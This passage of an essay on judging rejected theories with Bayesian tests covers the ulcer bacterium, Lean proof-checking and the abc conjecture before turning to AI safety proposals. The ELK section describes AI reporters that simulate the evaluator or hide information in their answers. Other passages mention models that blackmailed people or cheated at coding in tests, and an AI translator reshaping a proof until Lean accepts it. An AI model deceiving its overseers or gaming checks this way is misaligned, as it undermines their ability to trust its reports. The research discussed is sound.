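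In 1984 Barry Marshall drank a culture of Helicobacter pylori, the bacterium he and Robin Warren suspected of causing ulcers, and developed an inflamed stomach. He didn't get an ulcer, so sceptics could still reasonably doubt that the bacterium caused them. In 1988 Marshall, Warren and their colleagues reported a better test, a trial with 100 ulcer patients. Ulcers came back within a year in 84% of the patients who still carried the bacterium and in 21% of those who had lost it. Other groups ran further trials, and in 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium. Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

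### Six tests

Since drift and the ulcer bacterium met resistance without anyone having to suppress them, being right and being rejected isn't enough to establish suppression. These questions help more:

| Test | What to expect from suppression | What to expect from ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| Do critics name a specific fault? | Vague or shifting objections, or attacks on the author | A fault that others can look up |
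| Did someone have both motive and means to block the work? | Someone who gains from the refusal and controls the outlets | At most a motive |
| Did independent or rival communities also reject it? | A better reception wherever the suspects have no power | Rejection there too |
| Do insiders with similar claims get the same treatment? | Insiders get through | Insiders fail as well |
| Does the verdict change when the author's name is hidden? | It improves | It stays about the same |
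| Can anyone check the claim without the community's consent? | Opponents obstruct the check or ignore its result | Nobody interferes, and the claim fails or the author never tries |

One test is whether critics name a specific fault in the work. Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents, and Wood showed that Blondlot still reported seeing N-rays after a prism was secretly removed from the apparatus. Lysenko's supporters, by contrast, dismissed genetics as bourgeois. The test can still mislead in two ways. Critics may be mistaken about the fault, as Riccioli was when he argued that stars would have to be enormous if the Earth orbited the Sun. Someone who wants to block a paper can also usually find a real but small fault to cite, so it is worth checking whether the journal has published papers by other authors with the same fault.

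Nearly everyone has a rival with a motive to suppress their work, but far fewer rivals have the means. Lysenko had the state behind him, and Macmillan's customers could withhold their textbook orders. Companies that sold acid-reducing drugs stood to lose from a cheap cure for ulcers, but they had no way to stop *The Lancet* from reporting one.

The reception in other communities is probably the most useful of the six, since people who block a theory rarely control their rivals. Western geneticists had good reason to publish what Lysenko had banned. German and British physicists had no stake in the reputation of their colleagues at Nancy, and their failure to see N-rays was an early sign of trouble. An author who says that rival communities are also suppressing her work is claiming a much larger conspiracy.

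Most geologists remained unconvinced of continental drift even when an insider argued for it. Arthur Holmes, one of Britain's most respected geologists, proposed around 1930 that slow currents in the Earth's interior carry the continents along, which was a far better mechanism than Wegener's. So it is hard to blame the rejection of drift on Wegener's being a meteorologist.

Hiding an author's name is a good way to test for bias in a large experiment, but not when a single author tries it. An experimenter would need about 130 reviewers in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting the gap that Huber and colleagues found between an unsigned paper and the same paper under an unknown name. An author learns very little from one rejection under her own name and one acceptance without it, because reviewers often disagree anyway. Anonymity also doesn't prevent prejudice against the idea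 itself.

Most of these tests could point to suppression and the theory could still be wrong, as Velikovsky's was. Only the check that requires nobody's consent gives direct evidence about whether the theory is true.

### Why silence is weak evidence either way

Silence is weak evidence of suppression. Someone who wants to suppress a theory has good reason to say nothing, since a stated objection can be answered, but an editor with 400 unread submissions also says nothing. If suppressors ignored 90% of what they dislike and busy editors ignored 80% of what they receive, silence would raise the probability of suppression from 5% to only 5.6%. Most of the tests also can't be applied to silence, because there is no fault to look up and no verdict to compare with another.

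Silence is more informative when the request was easy to answer. The post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* advises people to write the shortest, simplest version of their hypothesis, politely ask for feedback, and simplify it further if they get none. Its author, eggsyntax, warns that telling scientists how important the idea is, especially at length, makes them less likely to take it seriously. The researcher could send three specialists a single question about whether her equation conflicts with the measurement. If two of them answer, the earlier silence was probably due more to the length of her manuscript than to any threat it posed to anyone's career.

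### Experiments and fresh models

Anyone with a theory about the physical world can test it without an editor's permission, if they can afford the experiment. eggsyntax recommends turning the theory into a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designing an experiment that would show whether it is false, and *preregistering* the test before running it. Preregistering means publishing the prediction and planned analysis before gathering any data. If the experiment costs too much, eggsyntax advises narrowing the hypothesis to something testable.

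Suppose the researcher's equation has a 95% chance of passing such a test if it is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong. Passing would multiply the odds that it is right by 19, raising a 1% probability to 16%. A second, independent pass would raise it to 78%. Failing the first test would instead lower the probability from 1% to about 1 in 1,900. It would take about 31 independent rejections to lower it that far if the field rejects 90% of true theories and 99% of false ones.

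Preregistration matters because those figures hold only if she runs a single analysis. If she tried twenty independent analyses and reported the best one, a wrong equation would have a 64% chance of passing at least once, and a pass would multiply the odds that her equation is right by no more than about 1.6.

One reader of the post objected that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or experiment, such as building instruments, fitting curves to data and explaining existing results. eggsyntax agreed with most of this but feared that people who had fooled themselves would seize on any exception. The objection seems right about science in general, but the researcher's theory can be tested by experiment. Even this reader thought that scientists who scoff at an underdog's theory would take notice if its author had carried out all the steps. Another reader complained that the post confused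 whether a theory is valid with whether a community will accept it. A successful experiment shows only that the theory passed that test, and its author may still spend years writing letters to persuade other scientists to take it up.

A much easier check, which eggsyntax puts first, is to ask an AI model that has no earlier context about the theory. The theory's author should use a new account if possible, or at least switch off memory and personalisation, and attach a document with the main claims and evidence. The suggested prompt refers to "the attached project" and ends by requesting an email to its author, so nothing in it suggests that the author is the one asking. It asks whether the mathematics is correct and tells the model to consider several hypotheses and give each a probability. Before reading the answer, the author should decide how much weight to give it.

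That last instruction applies conservation of expected evidence. If the model would report a fatal error in 90% of wrong theories and 20% of right ones, a report of a fatal error multiplies the odds that the theory is right by about 0.22, and a clean report multiplies them by 8. An author who plans to become more confident after a clean report therefore has to become less confident after a report of a fatal error. She also can't keep asking until she gets an answer she likes. With five independent attempts, a wrong theory would get at least one clean report 41% of the time, so getting one would multiply the odds by only 2.4.

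She could estimate the two error rates by running the same prompt on a few dozen recent papers whose errors or successes are already known and counting the model's mistakes. This would also show whether the prompt makes the model too harsh, which is possible because it mentions that some people have been fooled into thinking they are doing real research. She should stop after the first answer or two, because eggsyntax warns that in a long discussion the new model may start to please her just as the old one did.

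### Proof-checking software

In pure mathematics, an author can have a proof checked by software, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking that many steps by hand is impractical, so a mathematician, or increasingly an AI system, rewrites the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step.

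In October 2026, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long and spread across more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days.

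The work exposed errors in arguments that the field had accepted for decades. Most were trivial, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned a key step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proves it by another route. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) points out that the theorem is true although its proof was wrong.

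Errors can survive review because reviewers already believe the conclusion. Google DeepMind recently formalised a paper by the computer scientist Noam Zeilberger and found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, and an easy fix. Zeilberger (2026) suspects that the referees read the passage a little too quickly because they believed the lemma, which was correct. If he is right, a dissident has a fair complaint, since referees who disbelieve her conclusion will presumably read her proof more slowly than they read their colleagues', whereas a proof checker such as Lean checks both in the same way.

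Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

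A reader could spot that mistake in two lines of code. The definitions behind Axiom's statement of the classification take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense, because a wrong definition of one of the 26 would leave the real group off the list, which would normally make the statement false. A definition that let in too many groups could still go undetected.

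Sometimes the formal statement differs from the advertised theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't said that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

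A valid formal proof may also differ from the proof that the author wrote. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translator can change the argument until it finds a version that Lean accepts. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem that Lean checked can still be correct. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found milder differences in Anthropic's Lean proof of that theorem. Some of its intermediate results are narrower than those in the papers they come from, but none of the differences he investigated revealed a mathematical error. If an AI system proves a rejected author's theorem, she was right that the theorem is true, but her own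 argument for it may still be wrong.

The researcher could use Lean to check that her equation follows from her assumptions, but she would still need the measurement to test whether those assumptions hold in nature.

### The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

The longest-running dispute that proof-checking might settle concerns the abc conjecture, which is about three whole numbers with no common factor, where a + b = c. The conjecture compares c with the product of the different primes that divide any of the three numbers. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, so c is larger than the product, which is unusual. The conjecture says that, for any power above 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

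In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof based on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Few people could follow it. In 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him and concluded that the argument failed at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. A journal accepted the 600-page proof in 2020. Mochizuki was its editor in chief (Yirka, 2020, *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published*), but his institute said that he had taken no part in the decision.

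Mochizuki puts much of the resistance to his theory down to people's behaviour, and his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) includes a section on "social/political dynamics versus mathematical truth". But by the tests above, this looks little like suppression. He is an eminent insider, his critics named the exact step they reject, and nobody stopped him from publishing. This doesn't settle whether the critics are right, which sympathetic experts have tried to find out.

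In March 2026 Japan's ZEN Mathematics Center announced that an international team had been working since 2023 to put the theory into a form that Lean can check. The team includes Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's, and two mathematicians who had earlier led the formalisation of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) collects statements from the team. Adam Topaz said that they kept getting stuck at one specific point. They could now describe it precisely, but didn't yet know whether they had found a gap or reached the limits of their own understanding. Hoshi, whose job was to explain the theory to the others, said that many of them still felt an insurmountable wall between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12.

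This is where Scholze and Stix had also stopped, and the team had spent far longer on it, with help from Mochizuki's side. That is some evidence against the proof, though weaker than a demonstrated error. One member of the team, Kiran Kedlaya, thinks the contradiction Scholze and Stix seemed to find came from a miscommunication, and he regards the status of the theory as unresolved. He also said he would use his own social capital to bring the theory to mainstream researchers if the project vindicated it, which makes it harder to believe that the field would suppress a correct proof.

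Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (April 2026) gives a different account. He says that the logic of the disputed part is very simple, and that he values Lean mainly for communicating it and only secondarily for verifying it. As he sees it, people won't study the theory until they are confident that it is correct, and they can't become confident without studying it. He reports that his group has written Lean code for the last part of the disputed step, but he calls it skeletal and not yet ready for the public. Even a finished version would show only that this last part follows from what comes before it, so it wouldn't reveal an error earlier in the argument.

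The mathematician Kirti Joshi holds a third position. He thinks Mochizuki's work is missing something, and he offers his own theory to supply it, with Mochizuki's theory as a special case.

The conjecture may since have been proved. On 7 December 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and a colleague had proved it with heavy use of Claude, along with a long list of other famous problems (Raw Story, *'The world will never be the same'*, 2026). By the next day they had released 41 Lean files containing the statements of theorems (Hunt, *Levent Alpöge*, 2026). Each had the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go, so there was no proof yet to check.

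Even a complete proof by this route would provide little support for Mochizuki's. A valid proof of the abc conjecture requires the conjecture to be true, so learning that it is true makes his proof slightly more likely to be valid. If a mathematician was already 95% sure of the conjecture, that probability rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. The step to Corollary 3.12 in Mochizuki's proof would be no clearer than before.

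### The researcher's ten replies

On the first test, only one of the ten replies names a specific fault. We would expect a reply like that if the theory were rejected for ordinary error, but a hostile editor could also have written it.

Some of the editors may have built careers on the old equation, which gives them a motive to dislike hers, but she can't point to anyone who could have told the editors at ten venues to block her. She also hasn't tried a rival community. The people who took the measurement may work in a neighbouring field with no attachment to the old equation, and engineers who use the result might welcome a better one.

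She could compare her treatment with that of insiders by searching the ten venues for papers that challenged the old equation. If professors have published several, with evidence no better than hers, she has a reasonable complaint. If professors' challenges have failed too, her lack of an academic post probably wasn't the problem. She could send her eleventh submission to a venue that hides authors' names, but she would learn almost nothing from one result.

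The remaining test is whether anyone can check the claim without the field's consent. Here she can do so by looking up the measurement, which might take her an afternoon. If the measurement is sound and her equation contradicts it, the editors' feelings about outsiders hardly matter. If the editor used the wrong value, she can point that out in a two-sentence reply.

### What to write down before submitting

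Before the first submission, the researcher should have listed the replies she might get and estimated how likely each would be if her theory were true and if it were false. Here is an invented example for a theory that starts at 1%, in a field that rejects 90% of true theories and 99% of false ones:

| Reply | If true | If false | Multiplies the odds by | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form letter or silence | 80% | 84% | 0.95 | 0.95% |
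| Refusal naming a fault that proves to be real | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Refusal naming a fault that proves to be mistaken | 9% | 5% | 1.8 | 1.8% |
| Acceptance | 10% | 1% | 10 | 9.2% |

Each column of probabilities has to add up to 100%, so she can't make every reply more likely if she is right.

A refusal does count in her favour if the critic looked for a fatal fault and wrongly claimed to find one. That critic has tested the theory a little, and critics make this mistake more often about true theories, which have no fatal fault to find. But she can count the 1.8 only after checking the criticism, and she has to be willing to find that it was correct.

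With this table she could have worked out how much her ten replies should change her confidence in the theory. If they were independent, the nine form letters and silences would together multiply her odds by about 0.64. If the editor's objection about the measurement holds, the probability that her theory is right falls to about 1 in 1,500. If the objection is mistaken, the probability is about 1.2%, slightly above where it started. An afternoon spent checking the measurement therefore matters far more than the nine other replies, and she might have realized this before spending three years on the work and submitting it ten times.

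She should also write down what experimental result, with its margin of error, would make her give up the equation, and the probability at which she would stop submitting and work on something else. Her figures will be rough, and she may have good reasons to revise them later. If she dates the page and gives her friend a copy, he can at least tell whether she changed the figures after the letter came.

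## Rejected proposals in AI safety

The researcher can check her equation in an afternoon because somebody has already made the measurement it has to match. Suppose she had instead spent her three years on a plan for keeping future AI systems honest. She would then be working in AI safety, and in particular on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Many plans in this field concern systems that nobody has built yet, so she and the people judging her plan would often have no measurement to check it against.

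The judges also disagree about what counts as success. In 2026 Paul Christiano returned as head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded. In *Returning to ARC* he put the chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%. This confused one reader, who thought existing methods hadn't aligned even current models. Christiano explained that by "break down" he meant that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He therefore counted methods as still working that had already failed by the reader's standard.

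*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One said that people rule out such a risk as impossible. Another said that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI. The second expert might think a researcher's plan pointless without finding a mistake in it, while the first might think the same plan urgent.

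AI safety proposals are often judged on internet forums, in prize contests and in grant rounds. A proposal can do well there because readers liked the post or because the plan fitted a budget, neither of which shows that it would work.

### A contest with published counterexamples

In early 2022 ARC held a contest on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report the information it has, including information that people can't check. In ARC's standard example, a security camera films a diamond. One model, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond, the picture will look normal, but the predictor's internal state may still contain information about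 the theft.

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. ARC calls one the "direct translator", which reports the information in the predictor, and the other the "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when an honest answer matters most.

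In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked for a training method that survived every counterexample published so far. A counterexample described a possible world in which the method would produce a reporter that gave bad answers despite having the knowledge to give better ones. Later entries also had to survive any new counterexamples ARC published during the contest. An entry that made ARC think of something new would earn at least $5,000, even if it didn't solve the problem. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to refute.

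The human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or a thief has faked the picture, while the direct translator's answers differ. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would think possible given the picture, then describes the one it chose. Its answers vary a great deal but give no information about the diamond. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

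Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI. The reporter could cheat by hiding information in its phrasing, and ARC gave only honourable mentions to entries that failed this way. Some entrants prevented this by allowing very few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC responded with a hypothetical reporter that hides information in its answers to questions the evidence doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. This counterexample required a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so ARC gave these proposals prizes even though they might still fail.

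The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Prizes went to 16% of the entries, but no entry is known to have solved the problem. ARC's summary gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which made up about 90% of the entries and included prizewinners.

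ARC also warned that failing to win was not a "consistent signal about the value of a proposal". It said that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had surely made mistakes it had no time to correct. It also found that most entrants had explored approaches it had already considered, so someone who won nothing had quite possibly submitted a reasonable idea that was already known.

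These rejections were still far more useful than form letters. An entrant could look up the counterexample to her kind of proposal, and the rules allowed her to argue that the situation it described was impossible. She could also send ARC a rough outline beforehand. ARC said it might reply, "We aren't easily able to understand this proposal at all", which is blunt but tells an author what to fix. The contest also seems to have found some able people. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists Jacob Hilton among those who shared the first $70,000, and he is now ARC's vice-president of research.

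### Where the problem stands now

ELK remains unsolved. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) defined it formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and proved a limit on one kind of solution. They call an answer honest if it reports what the AI itself considers most probable. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and an AI learns from the labels. Even if every label is right, training can't distinguish an AI that has learned to recognise correct code from one that has learned to predict the engineer's verdict. The two AIs give different answers when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

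Their main theorem covers any training strategy that does not favor one AI over another when both are equally capable. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, the strategy may produce an AI that simulates the evaluator instead of being honest. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will simulate the evaluator.

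The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that such a strategy can't guarantee honesty, but not how often the strategy would fail. It also doesn't rule out methods that inspect a model's internal workings, which ARC had recommended to entrants in 2022 because it suspected that better data alone wouldn't be enough. In one respect the result is stronger than ARC's counterexamples, which all relied on a mismatch between the AI's concepts and ours. Friedl and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even if people and the AI describe the world with the same variables.

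They offer no solution, but others are still trying to find one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that it will later answer as an ideal evaluator would want. ARC is trying to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, and to use the explanations in training. Christiano gives this work about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

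If a researcher now proposed to make AI honest purely by rewarding correct answers, a reviewer could cite a proof to reject any claim that the method guarantees honesty. In 2021 the reviewer would have had only an informal argument, so the researcher would have learned less from the rejection, even though her plan would have been no better.

### An earlier prize

ARC's contest had a smaller predecessor, the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019 to encourage better work on the subject. LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, records the results:

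| Round | Entries | Winners | Winners per 100 entries | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 6 | 15 | $15,000 |
| Second | 37 | 5 | 14 | $15,000 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | 17 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | 4 | 40 | $20,000 |

(The same page gives the total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

An entrant's chance of winning more than doubled between the third round and the fourth, when the organisers doubled the prize money and received fewer entries. Those changes explain the increase better than a doubling in the quality of the ideas would. According to the page, the prize had limited participation and impact partly because it lacked prestige and took time to run. Overall, 17 of the 99 entries won (17%), almost the same share as in the ELK contest. This is probably a coincidence, since one contest had a defined standard for winning and the other rewarded good work in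 general.

### Rejected posts on LessWrong

Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, where a team member reviews each new user's first post or comment before it appears. Since 2023 the site has displayed most of the submissions it rejects, usually with a reason. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that when the moderators rejected posts privately, nobody could catch their mistakes, and they often disagreed among themselves. They also disliked their other option, letting weak posts through for users to vote down, because it wasted many people's time and the posts turned up in search results. An author who thinks a rejection was wrong can message the moderators, raise the matter in a monthly discussion thread, or write a post about it.

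The standard grounds for rejection include:

- low-quality or introductory material about AI
- failure to address earlier discussion of the topic
- an introduction that doesn't make the point clear
- muddled reasoning, or neglect of habits the site expects, such as defining terms and stating uncertainty
- gratuitous offensiveness

An undated copy of LessWrong's *Moderation Log*, apparently from late 2024, shows ten such labels on recently rejected posts. Three are for low-quality or introductory AI content, three for an unclear introduction, one for ignoring earlier discussion, and one for the layout of an abstract. Another gives no reason except the high bar for new users, and in the tenth, the moderator couldn't tell offhand whether the post contained anything new. The posts included a proposed alternative to the wheel that would lead to flying cars, a description of a divine fabric that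 records every thought, and a sensible question about whether some computations are too unpredictable for superintelligence to be possible.

None of the ten labels means that the author's main claim is false, though the sample is small and happens not to include muddled reasoning, which is closer to a judgement on the claim. An author who receives one of these labels learns mostly about her presentation. She can rewrite the introduction or read the earlier discussion, but she has little reason to lower her confidence in the theory and no reason to raise it.

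AI-written text has made LessWrong's moderators stricter. The 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. It allowed established users to use AI if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words, checked every claim and avoided typical chatbot style. The moderators later admitted that this had amounted to a ban in practice and that they had enforced it very inconsistently on established users.

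The 2026 rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* require authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks, including text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised. Authors need not label light editing, or facts and arguments that they found with a model's help and put into their own words. The site now automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI-text detector, even those from established users. The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. An author should be able to explain why she is so confident of a claim, and she may not be able to if a model chose the wording.

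Critics can fairly complain that this filter judges writing style and the writer's standing in the community. The moderators say they will know substantial AI editing when they see it, and one wrote that both the detector's score and whether a text "smells" of AI affect the decision. Several established users objected that they dictate their posts and have a model tidy the transcript, and one feared having to label a whole series. The moderators told them that light editing after transcription was fine. A newcomer who works the same way may never get the chance to explain this, and her first post must also meet a higher standard.

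The moderators have reason to treat newcomers differently, because they can't quickly check every idea and an established writer has a record to go on. They say established users also misjudge their own AI-assisted text, but less often. Still, an author may learn very little from a filter that is sensible for readers. If the researcher had a chatbot polish her plan and the detector rejected it, she would know that it was responding to the wording. A good plan and a bad plan with the same polish would get the same score, so the likelihood ratio for her would be 1. But for a moderator who knows nothing about her, machine-written prose is some evidence against her theory if chatbots that encourage imagined discoveries also write them up.

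The list of rejected posts is public, so critics can test their complaint. They could mix a hundred rejected posts with a hundred accepted ones, remove the names, rewrite them all in the same plain style and ask specialists to rate the ideas. One reader who browsed the list when it opened found an article in Chinese, a video message to Yudkowsky and a post from someone who heard voices at night, and respected the moderators more afterwards. But that is only one reader's impression, based on posts that still had their original names and style.

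### Grants

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round of its Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is under 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. The first stage assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Shortlisted applicants then got help with their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a board made the final choice.

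An earlier programme funded research on protecting infrastructure and institutions from AI-related risks. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that the programme received over 300 applications and made 20 awards of up to £200,000, so fewer than 7% of applications succeeded.

Adding these two rounds to the two prizes gives roughly 1,400 submissions and 129 successes, or about 9%. That figure is useless to the researcher because the four sets of judges were answering different questions. ARC asked whether it could break an idea with a counterexample it already had. The grant reviewers asked whether a particular team could carry out a project that hadn't started, so they might turn down a good idea because its author had no laboratory. A forum moderator asks whether a post is worth readers' time. What counts as one submission also differs, since one person could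 send ARC several proposals, while a whole department might send in a single grant application.

Whether a proposal is funded also depends on how much money is available. The Alignment Project began with just over £15 million, and new partners raised the total to £27 million. Without the extra money, the AI Security Institute would presumably have rejected some of the 60 projects it funded, though they would have been just as good. The announcement of the awards promised another round in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. An applicant who narrowly missed out may therefore have nowhere to send an improved version, whatever its merits.

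Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. One of its $50,000 first prizes was for an argument that investors in financial markets don't expect either aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years. Another went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution gives no evidence for a sudden leap in AI capability that alignment fails to keep up with. A second-place prize went to an essay with an estimate of less than 1% for the chance of deceptive AI. These awards count against the idea that the field simply blocks unwelcome conclusions. They are weaker evidence about how it treats outsiders, since the largest award, $75,000, went to a forecasting institute that Open Philanthropy was already funding.

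### The history of AI risk as an argument for rejected ideas

People with rejected ideas about AI safety can point to the field's own history. In 1951 Turing suggested that machines would eventually take control. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. For decades few AI researchers took such warnings seriously. As late as 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned about the dangers, and governments began to fund research on them. People with rejected ideas can argue that if experts were wrong to dismiss AI risk, today's rejected ideas deserve some belief as well.

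The argument that worries about AI existential risk were once ridiculed and are now taken seriously repeats Wegener's case with a newer example, and it leaves out the ridiculed ideas that people have since forgotten. Saying that an idea is taken seriously also describes its acceptance, not its truth. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that a month after Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned how much attention these worries deserved, and the dispute continues. Most people who changed their minds presumably did so because AI systems progressed rapidly, not because the worries had earlier been dismissed.

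A weaker version of the argument is more reasonable. A field that has dismissed one serious idea without examining it may be a poor judge of others, and anyone who learns this should give its rejections less weight. Suppose someone used to think that a rejection divides an idea's odds by five, and now thinks that it only halves them. An idea that started at 1% then falls to about 0.5% after a rejection, instead of 0.2%. It is still less probable than it was before the rejection.

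Sceptics can use the same history to argue against AI risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds that hardly any scholarly publications systematically develop the sceptics' position, although the media cover it widely. If academic neglect were evidence for an idea, it would now support the sceptics, as it would once have supported their opponents.

### The charge that arguments for catastrophe are unfalsifiable

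Critics have also accused people who warn of AI catastrophe of protecting their theory from evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes one such critic, the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards arguments about existential risk from AI as religious speculation because, in his view, they lack testable hypotheses.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the charge more carefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which criticizes Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that current training methods will give AI systems strange goals, and that a superintelligent AI with such goals would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they ask for a theory that has evidence behind it. They argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable"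 if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or that models this capable would be fairly easy to make friendly, and afterwards said their theory had been compatible with both all along. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its goals, because companies train it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that people could say the same about anyone. They argue that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

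In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply to that essay, S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model with hostile goals would gain nothing by attempting a takeover. If that is right, the lack of attempts is about equally likely whether the theory is true or false. This is a legitimate auxiliary hypothesis, but like the researcher's explanation of her form letters, it can only cancel evidence against the theory.

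Yudkowsky's own rule also applies to the bad behaviour cited in the book's online appendix, such as models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated at coding. Suppose such incidents had a 90% chance of appearing by now if the theory is true, and a 60% chance if one of its rivals is. Their appearance then multiplies the odds on the theory by 1.5. Anyone who counts them as evidence for the theory has to accept that their absence would have multiplied the odds by 0.25.

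Barnett and colleagues argue that the incidents do not support the theory, because blackmail and cheating are human faults rather than alien ones. S.K. objects that GPT-4o's fascination with spirals was hardly human, and that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, given what humans have done. Neither side seems to have said in advance which behaviour would count as alien, so each can classify the incidents afterwards to suit its view.

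The critics call the theory unfalsifiable, but they also write that it would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If the theory predicts that, it is falsifiable, and they think it has failed. Both complaints can be fair only if the failed prediction counts against the theory and the charge of unfalsifiability counts against how its supporters defend it. Other critics treat the case as open to examination. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, re-examines the chain from intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Kraus (2025) calls the case unsettled in the title of a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, which is a different complaint from calling it untestable.

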